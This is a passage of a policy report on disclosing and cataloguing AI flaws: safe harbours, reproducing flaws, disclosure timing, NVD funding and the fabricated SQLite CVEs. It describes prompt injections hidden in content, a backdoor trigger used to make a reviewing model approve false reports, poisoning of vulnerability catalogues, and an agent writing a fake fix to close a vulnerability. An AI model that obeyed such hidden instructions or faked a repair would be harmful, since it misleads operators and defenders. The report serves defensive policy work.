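Researchers therefore want a safe harbour, a promise that they won't face penalties if they follow certain rules. Piao and colleagues found some form of this promise in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of the others. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard version for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. *Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's guide to its general scheme, excludes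 research done for extortion and tells researchers to ask before doing anything borderline.

The AI version covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, which is a serious limitation for products made from several companies' parts. If Quillby adopted it, the researcher could safely test Quillby's own model. But the assistant sends difficult questions to Corvane, and Quillby can't give permission on Corvane's behalf. The researcher may not be able to tell which model answered.

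US state laws on advanced AI haven't filled the gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by Disclose.io, a project that supports security researchers, reviewed ten bills, four of which had become law. None restricts researchers or gives them a safe harbour when they use an advanced model in authorised security work. Disclose.io worries that a legal duty to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks will give developers another reason to refuse researchers' requests, but presents this as an inference. Connecticut's law is the most helpful because it defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access, which excludes authorised tests, though a developer could still block them.

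Some developers prefer to choose their testers. OpenAI selects outside experts for its network through applications and assigns them to particular projects. CyberScoop reports that some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Such arrangements give researchers clear permission, but they are a poor substitute for reports from people the developer didn't invite, because the developer decides who tests and what they examine.

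### Confirming a flaw that comes and goes

Suppose the researcher sends Quillby one wording that works 6 percent of the time, and an employee tries it ten times. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54 percent, so Quillby is more likely than not to conclude that the report is wrong. With 50 attempts, the chance of missing the flaw falls to about 5 percent.

This matters because some companies exclude results they can't reproduce. Piao and colleagues found five that gave this reason for rejecting certain AI flaws, including Meta, whose policy refers to problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". The rule is reasonable for most software bugs, but if companies apply it strictly to language models, they will reject real flaws. A fairer rule would require the researcher to state the success rate and the company to make enough attempts to test it.

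The company also needs to test the right system. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it (for example, through a website or another company's product) and the reporter's location. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. With a hosted model, the version the reporter tested may no longer exist by the time an employee reads the report.

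In a more structured public exercise at the DEF CON 32 security conference, participants received descriptions of what a model was and wasn't supposed to do, and had to submit statistically valid evidence that it had failed. An independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues cite the exercise as a sign that structured outside testing can work at scale. It's less clear who would pay for a panel to handle everyday reports, or how it would get access to a company's secret model.

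### Telling the other suppliers

If the same adversarial prompt works on several companies' models, all of those companies need the report. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The researcher therefore has to complete a different form for each company. The forms in the survey had between seven and 53 fields. If the researcher stops after the first form, the other companies' models may remain vulnerable.

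In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and some of the same colleagues had already proposed reforms to how outsiders report flaws in general-purpose AI. They thought that flaw reporting wasn't streamlined and that one organisation's report didn't easily fit another's system. They also favoured a broad definition of a flaw, which resembles the wider part of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability but covers safety and other undesirable effects as well as security.

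FLARE-AI, their 2026 tool, puts much of this into practice. The researcher fills in one form and can send it to several developers, coordinators and databases. The form begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because possessing such material can be illegal, the form stops the submission if the reporter answers "yes" to the last question and directs them to the appropriate authorities. Other reporters must complete only six fields and can fill in up to 30.

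The tool then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the model the researcher named. By default it keeps no copy, which reduces the risk of an intruder stealing a collection of reports on unfixed flaws. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the designers changed the form in response. But nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also doesn't handle flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which the designers left for future work, so it couldn't find the owners of models descended from Linnet.

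*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes another way to distribute reports. Coordination centres would label each report, and organisations would subscribe to the labels that concern them. Meta, for example, could receive every report about Llama 3.3, and a government agency could receive every report that affects cybersecurity. With good lineage records, a centre could also offer a subscription to reports of flaws in Quillby's model or its ancestors. Quillby would then learn of a problem in Linnet even if the researcher who reported it didn't know Quillby existed.

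A report is more likely to leak when more companies receive it. Suppose each recipient independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with five recipients and about 55 percent with 40. A researcher who wants to warn every company with a model derived from Linnet should probably assume that the details will leak, and include in the first message only what the recipients need to protect themselves.

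### Waiting for a fix that may never come

The waiting period gives a supplier time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. That reason is much weaker when the supplier can only partly fix the flaw. For example, according to Piao and colleagues, OpenAI excluded some problems with its models from its bounty programme because they "cannot be fixed directly".

In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer and colleagues compared nine databases and collections of AI incidents as they stood in June 2025. Five relied on public sources such as research papers and news stories, and only three contained incidents that others could reproduce. They also identified seven differences between AI security and ordinary cybersecurity, including that defences against AI attacks are immature and that it can be impossible to prove whether data, weights or code caused a failure. *Mind the Gap* is a position paper based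 on this comparison and earlier research, and it includes no new experiment or survey of companies' policies.

Bieringer and colleagues argue that it remains an open question how to set a waiting period before disclosure when there may be no fix. They propose a "disclosure dataset", for which organisations would collect harmful prompts and other inputs over time and share them in batches, so that everyone could use the latest batch to strengthen their systems. Sharing in batches would also save companies from running a full legal and technical response for every prompt, which matters if reports arrive in large numbers.

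This would work well for routine material but badly for emergencies. If companies shared a batch every three months, the refund wording could go unshared for weeks while attackers used it. Any such scheme would need an exception for flaws that attackers are already exploiting or that could cause serious harm. The proposal also doesn't specify who would receive the batches or how long they would stay private.

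The waiting period still has a purpose if operators can reduce the damage. Quillby could add an approval step in a day, and Corvane could block the wording in a week, even if neither can stop its model from following hidden instructions in general. It would therefore make sense to end the wait once suppliers have had a reasonable chance to take such precautions, or on a fixed date if they do nothing. Under its terms, as CyberScoop describes them, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing. Without an agreed deadline, that coordination could go on indefinitely if no complete fix is likely.

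After the wait, the refund case might produce several public records. Quillby's missing approval step could qualify for a CVE identifier. The results for Linnet 8B and its descendants would probably fit better in a collection of evidence such as AVID. Unless someone links these records, a reader may not realise that the same wording affects both the shop assistant and the models.

### The case for publishing in full

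Publication helps defenders, who can't protect themselves from a flaw they have never heard of. A private report to Corvane doesn't help Corvane's rivals unless Corvane shares it, and it doesn't help a hospital that downloaded Linnet without telling the developer. Coordinators can notify the companies on their list, but only a public record can reach operators nobody knows about.

Suppliers also tend to act faster under pressure. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that companies patched software much faster when outsiders disclosed flaws. Evidence for AI is more limited, but one case suggests that companies can easily ignore private reports. According to Piao and colleagues, researchers told several companies that manipulated text could mislead their commercial language models. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies made no fix at the time.

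Other people also need the details to check a claim. If the researcher says that a wording succeeds 6 percent of the time but doesn't publish the wording, nobody else can find out whether the evaluator miscounted. Customers can't check the supplier either. Quillby might block one exact sentence and announce that it has solved the problem. Someone with the original test inputs could easily show that a slightly changed sentence still works.

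### The case against

Attackers read public databases too. Turning a description of a software bug into a working attack takes some skill, but a prompt that misleads a model is often a complete attack that anyone can copy and paste.

If no full fix exists, the attack may remain useful for years. This is especially likely for open-weight models, because their developers can't recall downloaded copies. Thousands of people might keep using the old version of Linnet even after its developer released a better one.

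Researchers can release withheld prompts later, but they also can't take back prompts they have already posted. When the effects of publication are hard to predict, this is a good reason to begin with less detail. It doesn't justify withholding the details permanently, because that leaves customers dependent on the supplier's word and may protect nobody if attackers already know the method.

### When publication helps defenders more

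*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to weigh these arguments. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI, concerned that people might misuse GPT-2, an early text generator, had delayed its full release. Critics of the delay often borrowed arguments from software security. One of two students who had reproduced GPT-2 objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

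Shevlane and Dafoe reply that a rule from one field may not suit another. Publishing software flaws often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a complete fix within weeks and distribute it cheaply. They contrast this with a researcher's 2003 publication of a flaw in physical locks that let people work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, so every affected building would have had to change its locks.

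On the attackers' side, their framework asks whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, it also considers how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. The answers can differ a lot between two AI flaws:

| Question | LiteLLM's faulty login check | Wording that misleads many models |
|---|---|---|
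| Would attackers learn of it anyway? | Probably, by studying the public code of the fix | They know the general method, but perhaps not this wording |
| Can they use it? | Easily | Easily, if they have the wording |
| Is there a good fix? | Yes, version 1.84.0 | Only a partial one |
| Can the fix reach everyone? | Yes, if operators upgrade | A hosted model's supplier can act centrally; nobody can update every copy of an open model |

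The answers support publishing the LiteLLM flaw along with its fix. They also support publishing that the wording problem exists and how to limit it, but withholding the exact text for a time. An open-weight model is like the building with the master key, because each owner has to replace their copy separately.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. This conclusion doesn't automatically apply to a flaw catalogue, because they were mainly discussing research that helps people use AI as a weapon, such as imitating a chief executive's voice on the telephone. That attack works because people trust familiar voices, a habit that is very hard to change. Flaws inside AI products are sometimes much easier to deal with. In Quillby's case, for example, an approval step would prevent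 most of the damage.

They also set aside the non-security benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and public oversight. A disclosure that slightly helps attackers could still be worthwhile if it is the only way the public can learn that a widely used model discriminates.

### What AI agents change

The framework dates from 2020, when an attacker needed a fair amount of expertise to turn a written description into a working attack. Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to make the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to use a piece of knowledge but not enough to discover it. AI agents that can read an advisory, write code and test it extend this zone to people with very little skill.

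But agents also help attackers find flaws for themselves. Suppose that attackers have a 2 percent chance each month of discovering a particular flaw independently. Over a three-month waiting period, the chance that they find it is about 6 percent. If agents raise the monthly chance to 20 percent, the three-month chance rises to about 49 percent, which makes long waiting periods much harder to justify.

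Faster attacks, by contrast, are a reason to publish less detail. Suppose that operators need 20 days to install a fix once a flaw becomes public. If attackers take 14 days to build a working attack, operators are exposed for six days. If agents cut the 14 days to one, operators are exposed for 19. Most of that exposure would remain even if the supplier had the fix ready on the day of publication, because installing it takes time.

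Defenders can also use agents to write patches, test their own systems and work out which products contain a faulty component. Agents will probably speed up some fixes more than others. An agent might rewrite a login check in minutes, but a hospital still has to approve the new version, and retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Attackers can also use agents to try thousands of variations against a filter. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that attackers can train their systems to evade published detection tools, and agents make this easier.

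Together, these changes favour telling defenders sooner and publishing the full details somewhat later, once operators have had time to act. They also make it riskier to publish a technical summary that leaves out the code. In 2020, a researcher could reasonably hope that this omission would stop most unskilled attackers, but an agent may now be able to fill in the missing parts. An early notice should therefore describe the affected systems, the possible damage and the precautions, with as little as possible about how the attack works.

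### Publishing less than everything

Between full publication and silence there are several options, each of which makes claims harder to check:

| Option | What the public sees | Who can check the claim | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary first, details later | Affected systems, harm and precautions | Suppliers at first, then everyone | Public checking during the delay |
| Vetted access to test inputs | Results and a description of the test | Approved researchers | Checking by anyone the gatekeeper refuses |
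| Sharing within an industry group | Perhaps nothing | Members | Nearly all outside checking |
| Aggregate statistics | Totals by type of flaw or supplier | Whoever holds the original reports | Any link to a particular model or test |

Publishing a summary first gives up the least, provided the details eventually appear. The researcher can publish a hash of the full report with the summary, so that readers can later confirm that nobody has rewritten the evidence. The hash is useless if the report never appears, so a fixed release date matters, even if the suppliers can ask to extend it.

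Some test inputs may be too dangerous to release for years. A custodian could let approved researchers use them under agreed conditions. Several independent teams could then repeat the refund test and publish their success rates, which would be fairly strong evidence even if the wording of the inputs stayed private. The weak point is the choice of researchers. If Corvane controls the list, it can leave out its critics, and if approval requires a large institution's support, many capable people won't qualify. The custodian should at least publish its criteria, the number of refusals and every result, including any that contradict the original claim.

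A closed industry group can move faster. Members could exchange the exact wording on the day somebody finds it, if they trust each other not to leak it or use it for commercial advantage. However, the law may discourage some sharing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, writing after the 2024 copyright ruling, noted that a 2015 US law broadly shielded organisations that shared information for cybersecurity purposes, but that protections for sharing other AI flaws were less clear. A group might therefore exchange prompt injections freely but hesitate to share evidence of discrimination.

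Closed groups are also likely to leave out small operators. Corvane might be a member and Quillby might not, even though both have the flaw. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the group had received a report, let alone whether its members had acted on it. Such a group could give useful early warnings, but a public catalogue would need it to release at least a summary after a set time.

Aggregate statistics are safest for suppliers but least useful for tracing. If a database reports 40 prompt injections in hosted models during a quarter, policymakers can see that the problem exists and perhaps whether it is growing, but Quillby learns nothing about Corvane. Readers also can't tell whether the 40 reports describe 40 flaws or one flaw in 40 products, and a rise might only mean that more people were looking for flaws.

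Bieringer and colleagues propose another compromise for companies that won't reveal their models. The company would identify the cause of a flaw and demonstrate it on a public model. Corvane could show, for example, that a type of hidden instruction misleads an open model, and other developers could then test their own. Anyone could check the demonstration, but outsiders couldn't check whether it matches what happened inside Corvane's system. If Corvane had misunderstood the cause, developers might fix the wrong problem.

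The independent body that Bieringer and colleagues want could deal with this by receiving the confidential reports and checking that the substitute model reproduces the flaw. It would also decide which data to publish, which to release only as totals, and which to show to approved researchers. Bieringer and colleagues consider a national government agency or insurance companies for the role, but prefer a separate organisation with regular audits.

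Such a body would let the public rely on one auditable verifier instead of many suppliers, each with commercial reasons for secrecy. That would be an improvement, though the public would still have to trust the verifier. It would be easier to trust if it also published its errors and released old test inputs once they no longer posed much danger, so that outsiders could check a sample of its past decisions.

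## Keeping the records accurate, current and funded

A catalogue needs people to check and correct its records for as long as anyone uses them. No AI catalogue has operated on a large enough scale to show what this costs. The best evidence comes from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Its analysts add severity scores, weakness types and product names to CVE records, and in February 2024 they began to fall badly behind.

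### What it costs to keep up

NVD's trouble began with its enrichment contract, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). NIST relied almost entirely on one contractor for this work. Only small businesses could hold the contract, and a larger company had bought the contractor in 2021. NIST knew by July 2022 that it would need a replacement but didn't have a new contract until May 2024, three months after the old one lapsed. The new analysts didn't finish training until that November. Meanwhile, CISA had stopped contributing to NVD's budget. It had paid nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half of the total.

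NIST announced that it would clear the backlog, then about 13,000 records, by the end of September 2024. That would have required processing roughly 6,200 records a month, and NIST had never processed more than 5,000. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000. NIST accepted all of the inspectors' recommendations, but its lawyers complained that the report left out legal duties that shape the work, such as a requirement to rate the severity of flaws in open-source software.

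If $3.8 million was half of NVD's budget, NVD had about $7.6 million in 2023, when the CVE list grew by about 28,000 records. That is roughly $270 per new record. Enrichment alone cost less, because the budget also paid for NVD's other work.

Analysts spend about 80 percent of their enrichment time adding severity scores and product names to vulnerability records, and product names take the most time. CISA started adding product names to CVE records in May 2024 and stopped that December, partly because the work was so slow. An AI catalogue would have to do the same work and may struggle with it, because people constantly rename, compress and merge models.

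### Which AI components NVD now leaves out

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. NIST (2026) attributed the change to a 263 percent rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up. NIST moved unenriched records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely scoring flaws that already had a severity score, and it now re-examines a changed record only if the change matters.

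NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* gives three categories that still have priority:

- vulnerabilities in CISA's KEV catalogue, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day
- vulnerabilities in software that the federal government uses
- vulnerabilities in "critical software", which includes programs that run with special privileges, control access to data, or have direct access to a network or computing resources

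NIST hasn't published a list of the AI products that qualify, but the definitions suggest how it might treat some familiar examples:

| AI component | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM gateway | Priority for flaws in KEV, and perhaps for others, because it controls access to credentials |
| DB-GPT | Probably low priority, unless a federal agency uses it |
| Tools for labelling data or tracking experiments | Probably low priority, unless a federal agency uses them |
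| Model weights and datasets | Outside all three categories in most cases, because few of their flaws have a CVE record to enrich |

The KEV category helps only after attackers have used a flaw. If LiteLLM hadn't qualified in some other way, the record of its faulty login check could have waited eight weeks, until CISA added the flaw to KEV.

A low-priority record often still has a severity score, because most CVE issuers supply one and CISA adds many of the rest. It is more likely to lack a product name, since NVD is now the only federal source of product names. Without one, a scanner may report nothing. Users of open-source packages such as DB-GPT can turn to GitHub's advisories or OSV, but buyers of commercial AI products have fewer alternatives. Users can email NIST to request enrichment only if they already know about the flaw.

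### More flaws, same reviewers

NIST's new policy came just before a much larger increase in CVE records. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counts high- and critical-severity records from only 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux, to avoid unreliable submissions from other issuers. The highest monthly count was about 490 before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. The count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

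The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026) gave the initial June figure of about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the earlier record. The ratio later fell to just over three because Epoch AI raised its figure for the earlier record from 440 when the underlying data changed.

Totals for all issuers have continued to rise, as Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows:

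| Month | New CVE records | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 3,672 | 1,359 |
| June 2026 | 7,815 | 4,125 |
| September 2026 | 14,922 | 7,748 |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 7,995 |

Forecasts of the number of records for 2026 have been too low. In April, Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) cited a Cisco engineer's prediction of 70,135. By September, a forecasting site expected 96,000. The monthly totals through November add up to about 106,000.

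AI probably found many of these flaws, but more people were also looking, and Epoch AI's data don't show how the flaws were discovered. Most are in ordinary software such as operating systems and browsers. They still affect an AI catalogue because they take up the time of the CVE issuers, analysts and open-source developers who also handle flaws in AI products. At November's rate, submissions would exceed NIST's entire 2025 output in less than two and a half months. Processing a year of records at that rate would cost about $56 million, at $270 each.

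### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

Some of the new records describe flaws that don't exist. In July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 security advisories, many of them about SQLite, a small database engine built into a huge number of programs. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, an investigation for the security company JFrog, Berger (2026) concluded that 54 of them were fabricated, probably by a language model. The other described a real bug, but with unverified details.

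The false reports got into the records because nobody had to reproduce the bugs. Anyone can request a CVE identifier through MITRE's public form, which doesn't properly verify who they are. Coopersmith (2026) explains in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that issuers that handle other people's code mostly work on an honour system, because they lack the money or equipment to check each claim. NVD then listed several of the SQLite flaws as critical. Red Hat gave one of these nonexistent flaws the maximum score of 10.0 and lowered it only to 7.6 the next day.

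Security analysts soon became suspicious and began emailing SQLite's lead developer on 29 July, as he describes in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026). The Linux company SUSE told him that it had run many of the records through Anthropic's Claude, which classified them as fabricated. For six of the records, JFrog compiled the supposedly vulnerable versions of SQLite and ran the attacks from the advisories, none of which caused a crash. The function named in one advisory was added years after the version in question, and another advisory cited line 3,555 of a file with 2,706 lines. JFrog also used an AI-text detector, but these checks against the code are much stronger evidence.

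MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, possibly including the one real bug. Hipp says that MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers and removed the records only after other organisations pressured it.

False records can do a lot of damage in a few days. Many companies have software that opens an urgent task whenever a critical vulnerability matches something in their inventory, and a great many inventories include SQLite. Berger warns that an AI agent might go further and change working code while trying to repair a function that doesn't exist. A person would probably notice that the function was missing, but an agent told to close every critical vulnerability might write something that looks like a fix.

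### Poisoning a catalogue on purpose

Nobody has established why someone submitted the SQLite reports. SQLite's own page on vulnerabilities points out that some researchers gain from the number and severity of the CVEs they write, which could be motive enough. A deliberate attacker could do more harm with fewer records. For example, they could:

- report a false flaw in a competitor's model
- mark a real flaw as fixed, so that operators stop looking for it
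- add false lineage links, so that a search for Linnet 8B's descendants returns thousands of unrelated models
- name a malicious release as the version that fixes a flaw
- hide instructions in a record's description for any AI agent that reads it

False claims about AI models are also harder to disprove. JFrog could show that a function was missing from SQLite's code, but if someone claims that a certain prompt makes Linnet reveal private data 1 percent of the time, a tester would need about 300 failed attempts to rule out that rate. An attacker could use a language model to write 100 such reports in an afternoon, and checking them all would take about 30,000 attempts.

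A catalogue should probably ask for evidence, such as the exact prompts, outputs and file hashes, and label each record as claimed, reproduced or disputed. CVE records can already carry a "disputed" tag. With these labels, automated tools could ignore claims that nobody has reproduced, or at least ask a person before acting on them. Identity checks could also protect the catalogue, but they would exclude researchers who use pseudonyms for good reasons.

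The catalogue should also keep a permanent history of who submitted and changed each record. The SQLite reports linked to the same GitHub repository, so once people distrusted a few, they could easily find the rest. Corrections also need to reach other databases that have copied a record. JFrog had to report its findings separately to GitHub, Red Hat and NVD because each had its own copy of the data. If a catalogue deletes a false record, other databases may keep their copies indefinitely. If it keeps the record visible and marks it "rejected", their software can detect the correction and act on it.

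### How AI records go out of date

AI records need more upkeep than records of conventional software vulnerabilities, because a true AI record can become misleading without anyone tampering with it. A CVE record for version 1.83.7 of a program stays true because that version never changes. Its description may need improving, but nobody has to repeat the test every month.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in Corvane's hosted model, and each week there is a 10 percent chance that Corvane changes the model without announcing it. After seven weeks, the chance that customers are still using the model the researcher tested is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. The record should therefore give the test date and an expiry date. After the expiry date, the status should change to "needs retesting" rather than "fixed", because nobody has shown that the flaw is gone.

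Retesting every flaw on a schedule would be expensive. A cheaper method is to send a hosted model a small, fixed set of questions each week and compare the answers with earlier ones. A clear shift would suggest that the model had changed and that its recorded flaws needed retesting. This wouldn't catch every update, and some shifts would be due to chance.

**Retired models.** When a company shuts down a hosted model, nobody outside the company can repeat the tests, but the record is still useful to an auditor investigating an old incident and to anyone who trained another model on its answers. Copies of a retired open-weight model stay in use, so marking a model "retired" must not imply that its vulnerabilities no longer matter.

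A test result can become outdated even if the model stays the same. An attack that failed in March may succeed in October because its wording has improved or the filter that blocked it has changed. When a test finds no vulnerabilities, the record should list the attacks the testers used, so that later readers can see which newer ones they didn't try.

If five researchers report the same jailbreak in different wordings, and each wording works on 20 models, a catalogue could end up with 100 records of what is arguably one flaw. Merging them into a single record would lose the success rates for individual models, but leaving them unlinked may lead readers to count 100 flaws. It makes more sense to keep each report as evidence and link them all to one flaw record. Editors need to be able to undo these links, because if two different flaws are mistakenly combined, people could close both after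 fixing only one.

The CVE Board is dealing with the opposite problem, in which one record covers several vulnerabilities. Minutes from the CVE Program show that in September 2026 the board planned to require one vulnerability per identifier by changing "SHOULD" to "MUST" in its rules. It also wanted a series of penalties for issuers that don't comply, with removal from the programme as the last resort. The change still needed drafting and a vote. The new rule should make scanning and scoring more precise, but it will add records when issuers already have too many.

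### Who pays for CVE and who runs it

The CVE programme nearly lost its funding in April 2025, when MITRE's contract with the US government came within hours of expiring. CISA extended the contract by 11 months, to March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. Meanwhile, members of the CVE Board announced a new non-profit organisation that could take over the programme, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025).

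The programme is no longer in immediate danger of losing its funding. Disclose.io's *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026) notes that the board heard in January 2026 that funding would not end suddenly. In June, DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) reported a proposal to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. A legal basis would make the programme harder to abandon. However, DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports that officials warned detailed rules could stop it from adapting.

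CISA wants to keep the CVE programme under government leadership and argues that a private operator would face conflicts of interest. The concern is reasonable because many of the companies with the money to run CVE also sell products that appear in it. But the 2025 funding scare happened under government sponsorship, so public control hasn't guaranteed stability.

In September 2026, CISA published a framework for improving CVE's quality. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four areas: governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. Possible measures of quality include how often issuers have to correct a record after publishing it. The framework contains no targets or deadlines.

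Experts who spoke to CyberScoop for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) supported the framework's aims but doubted some of the details. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, objected that it ignores the growing share of CVE records with no machine-readable product identifier. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said CISA could already measure many of the proposed indicators but doesn't publish the results. Alrich's objection matters more for tracing flaws, because a record without an identifier can be accurate and well written and still match nothing in anybody's inventory. The CVE Consumer Working Group, a group of CVE users, is drafting its own measures in the *CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework*, which starts from the tasks people use the data for.

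On 19 November, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still described the framework as a plan and cited the forecast of 96,000 CVEs for the year, which the total passed that month. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, CISA's head of vulnerability response and a member of the CVE Board, was leaving the agency and planned to start a new job in November.

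NIST has asked the public how to rebuild NVD. Its request for information, published on 12 August, had 30 questions and a deadline of 13 October (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026). According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), one topic was whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for a world with much more AI. An industry response covered by IT Brief New Zealand proposed making CVE issuers and software makers responsible for complete records, while NIST would set the rules and distribute the data.

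The Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute replied jointly. Their reply, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system. The same three people wrote the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* in October 2025. It proposes replacing CVE with a Global Vulnerability Catalog funded by several governments, companies and philanthropies. The catalogue would issue identifiers, keep the basic records and automatically reject records in the wrong format. Countries or regions would then build their own services on top of it. The plan also asks CISA to consider publishing more about the current programme, including its annual budget, since outsiders would find it hard to share the cost without knowing what it is.

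### Central, federated and volunteer designs

Some of this division already exists. The European Union's vulnerability database is a separate service, but it still depends partly on the American programme because it uses CVE identifiers. GCVE is more decentralised because participating organisations can issue their own identifiers without waiting for a central body. This removes a single point of failure, but one flaw can more easily end up with several identifiers.

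| Design | Main advantage | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Central, like NVD | One format and one place to send corrections | Enrichment almost stopped when one contract lapsed |
| Federated, with several databases sharing records | Others can continue if one stops | Databases disagree, and agencies repeat each other's work |
| Volunteer | Contributors know the subject and cost little | Work depends on their spare time |

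Contributors to a federated system can duplicate a considerable amount of work. CISA began its own enrichment programme in May 2024 without coordinating with NIST, although both used the same contractor. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found at least 21,000 cases in which the two agencies had done the same task for the same record, which cost NIST about $200,000. That is a small share of NVD's budget, and arguably a fair price for having a second source during a crisis. But NIST couldn't use CISA's work for months, because NIST's system couldn't show which agency had supplied each piece of data. An AI catalogue should record the source of every field from the start.

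Volunteers are most valuable when they know the software or model better than anyone else. When someone suggested that SQLite become a CVE issuer to control its own records, Hipp looked at the procedure and replied that he already had enough process in his life. The CVE Board has a similar difficulty, and in September it was looking for ways to reduce the workload of its working group leaders. A catalogue can reasonably ask a model's developer to confirm a record, but depending on volunteers for urgent weekend corrections would be unwise.

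For AI, one shared set of identifiers would probably work best, with several organisations adding details under their own names. Paid staff would handle disputes and security emergencies, while developers and researchers would supply most of the evidence. Funding should come from more than one source and cover several years, because the National Vulnerability Database took about nine months to get a full team of analysts back after its contract lapsed.

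### Letting AI draft and check records

With submissions rising this fast, AI will have to do some of the work. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, an AI tool being developed to enrich vulnerability records. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announces a 17 September webinar on an AI agent that enriches NVD records and its early results. AVID's toolkit already uses an agent to draft reports from web pages.

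AI seems best suited to checks that have a definite answer. A program can check whether a function exists in a given version of SQLite, whether a file has 3,555 lines, or whether a model's hash matches the one in a record. SUSE's use of Claude suggests that a language model can quickly spot such fabrications. A catalogue could run these checks on every submission before publishing it, at little cost.

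Severity scores are a much harder test. The inspectors had three cybersecurity specialists score a random sample of vulnerabilities, with two specialists scoring each one. The two gave identical ratings on every part of the score in only 8 of 69 cases (12 percent), and an AI model was about as inconsistent. Requiring identical ratings is a strict standard, since two assessors can differ on one item and still arrive at similar scores. NIST also points out that its own analysts have months of training. Even so, an AI's accuracy is difficult to measure when qualified people disagree about the right answer.

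Product names fall in between. There is usually a correct answer, but finding it can take investigation, and mistakes go straight into customers' scanners. If AI assigned product names to 17,000 records a month and got 2 percent wrong, it would add 340 bad records a month. People couldn't review all 17,000, but they could check a random sample of 500 and expect to find about ten errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate.

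*NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* lists several ways such a system could fail. It might state a precise range of versions with no evidence. It might miss an affected product, and nobody would notice because people rarely check what a tool didn't flag. A later model might be trained on the mistakes of an earlier one. Attackers could write descriptions that manipulate the AI reading them. Disclose.io therefore wants NIST to publish error rates, label AI-generated data, set a time limit for handling corrections, and have people review anything that affects legal compliance. The labels are especially useful because they would let developers keep AI-written records out of training data.

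Another reason for caution is that a model reviewing submissions to a catalogue of AI flaws may itself have the flaw it is checking. If the catalogue used a model descended from Linnet 8B, that model might contain Linnet's backdoor. An attacker could then put the trigger phrase in a false report, followed by an instruction to approve it. The catalogue could reduce this risk by using two models from unrelated families and sending any disagreement to a person. To choose unrelated models, it would need reliable records of their lineage.

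## Why suppliers disclose or withhold information

Suppliers have to write many of the records in a shared catalogue because nobody else has the information. The work costs them money, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a supplier, Corvane, spends $20,000 a year keeping a full public record of its hosted model. The record saves Corvane $5,000 a year in support calls and saves Corvane's 500 customers $200 each in investigations, or $100,000 in total. Unless customers will pay more for a documented model or refuse to buy an undocumented one, Corvane loses $15,000 a year on the record, even though its customers save five times what the record costs.

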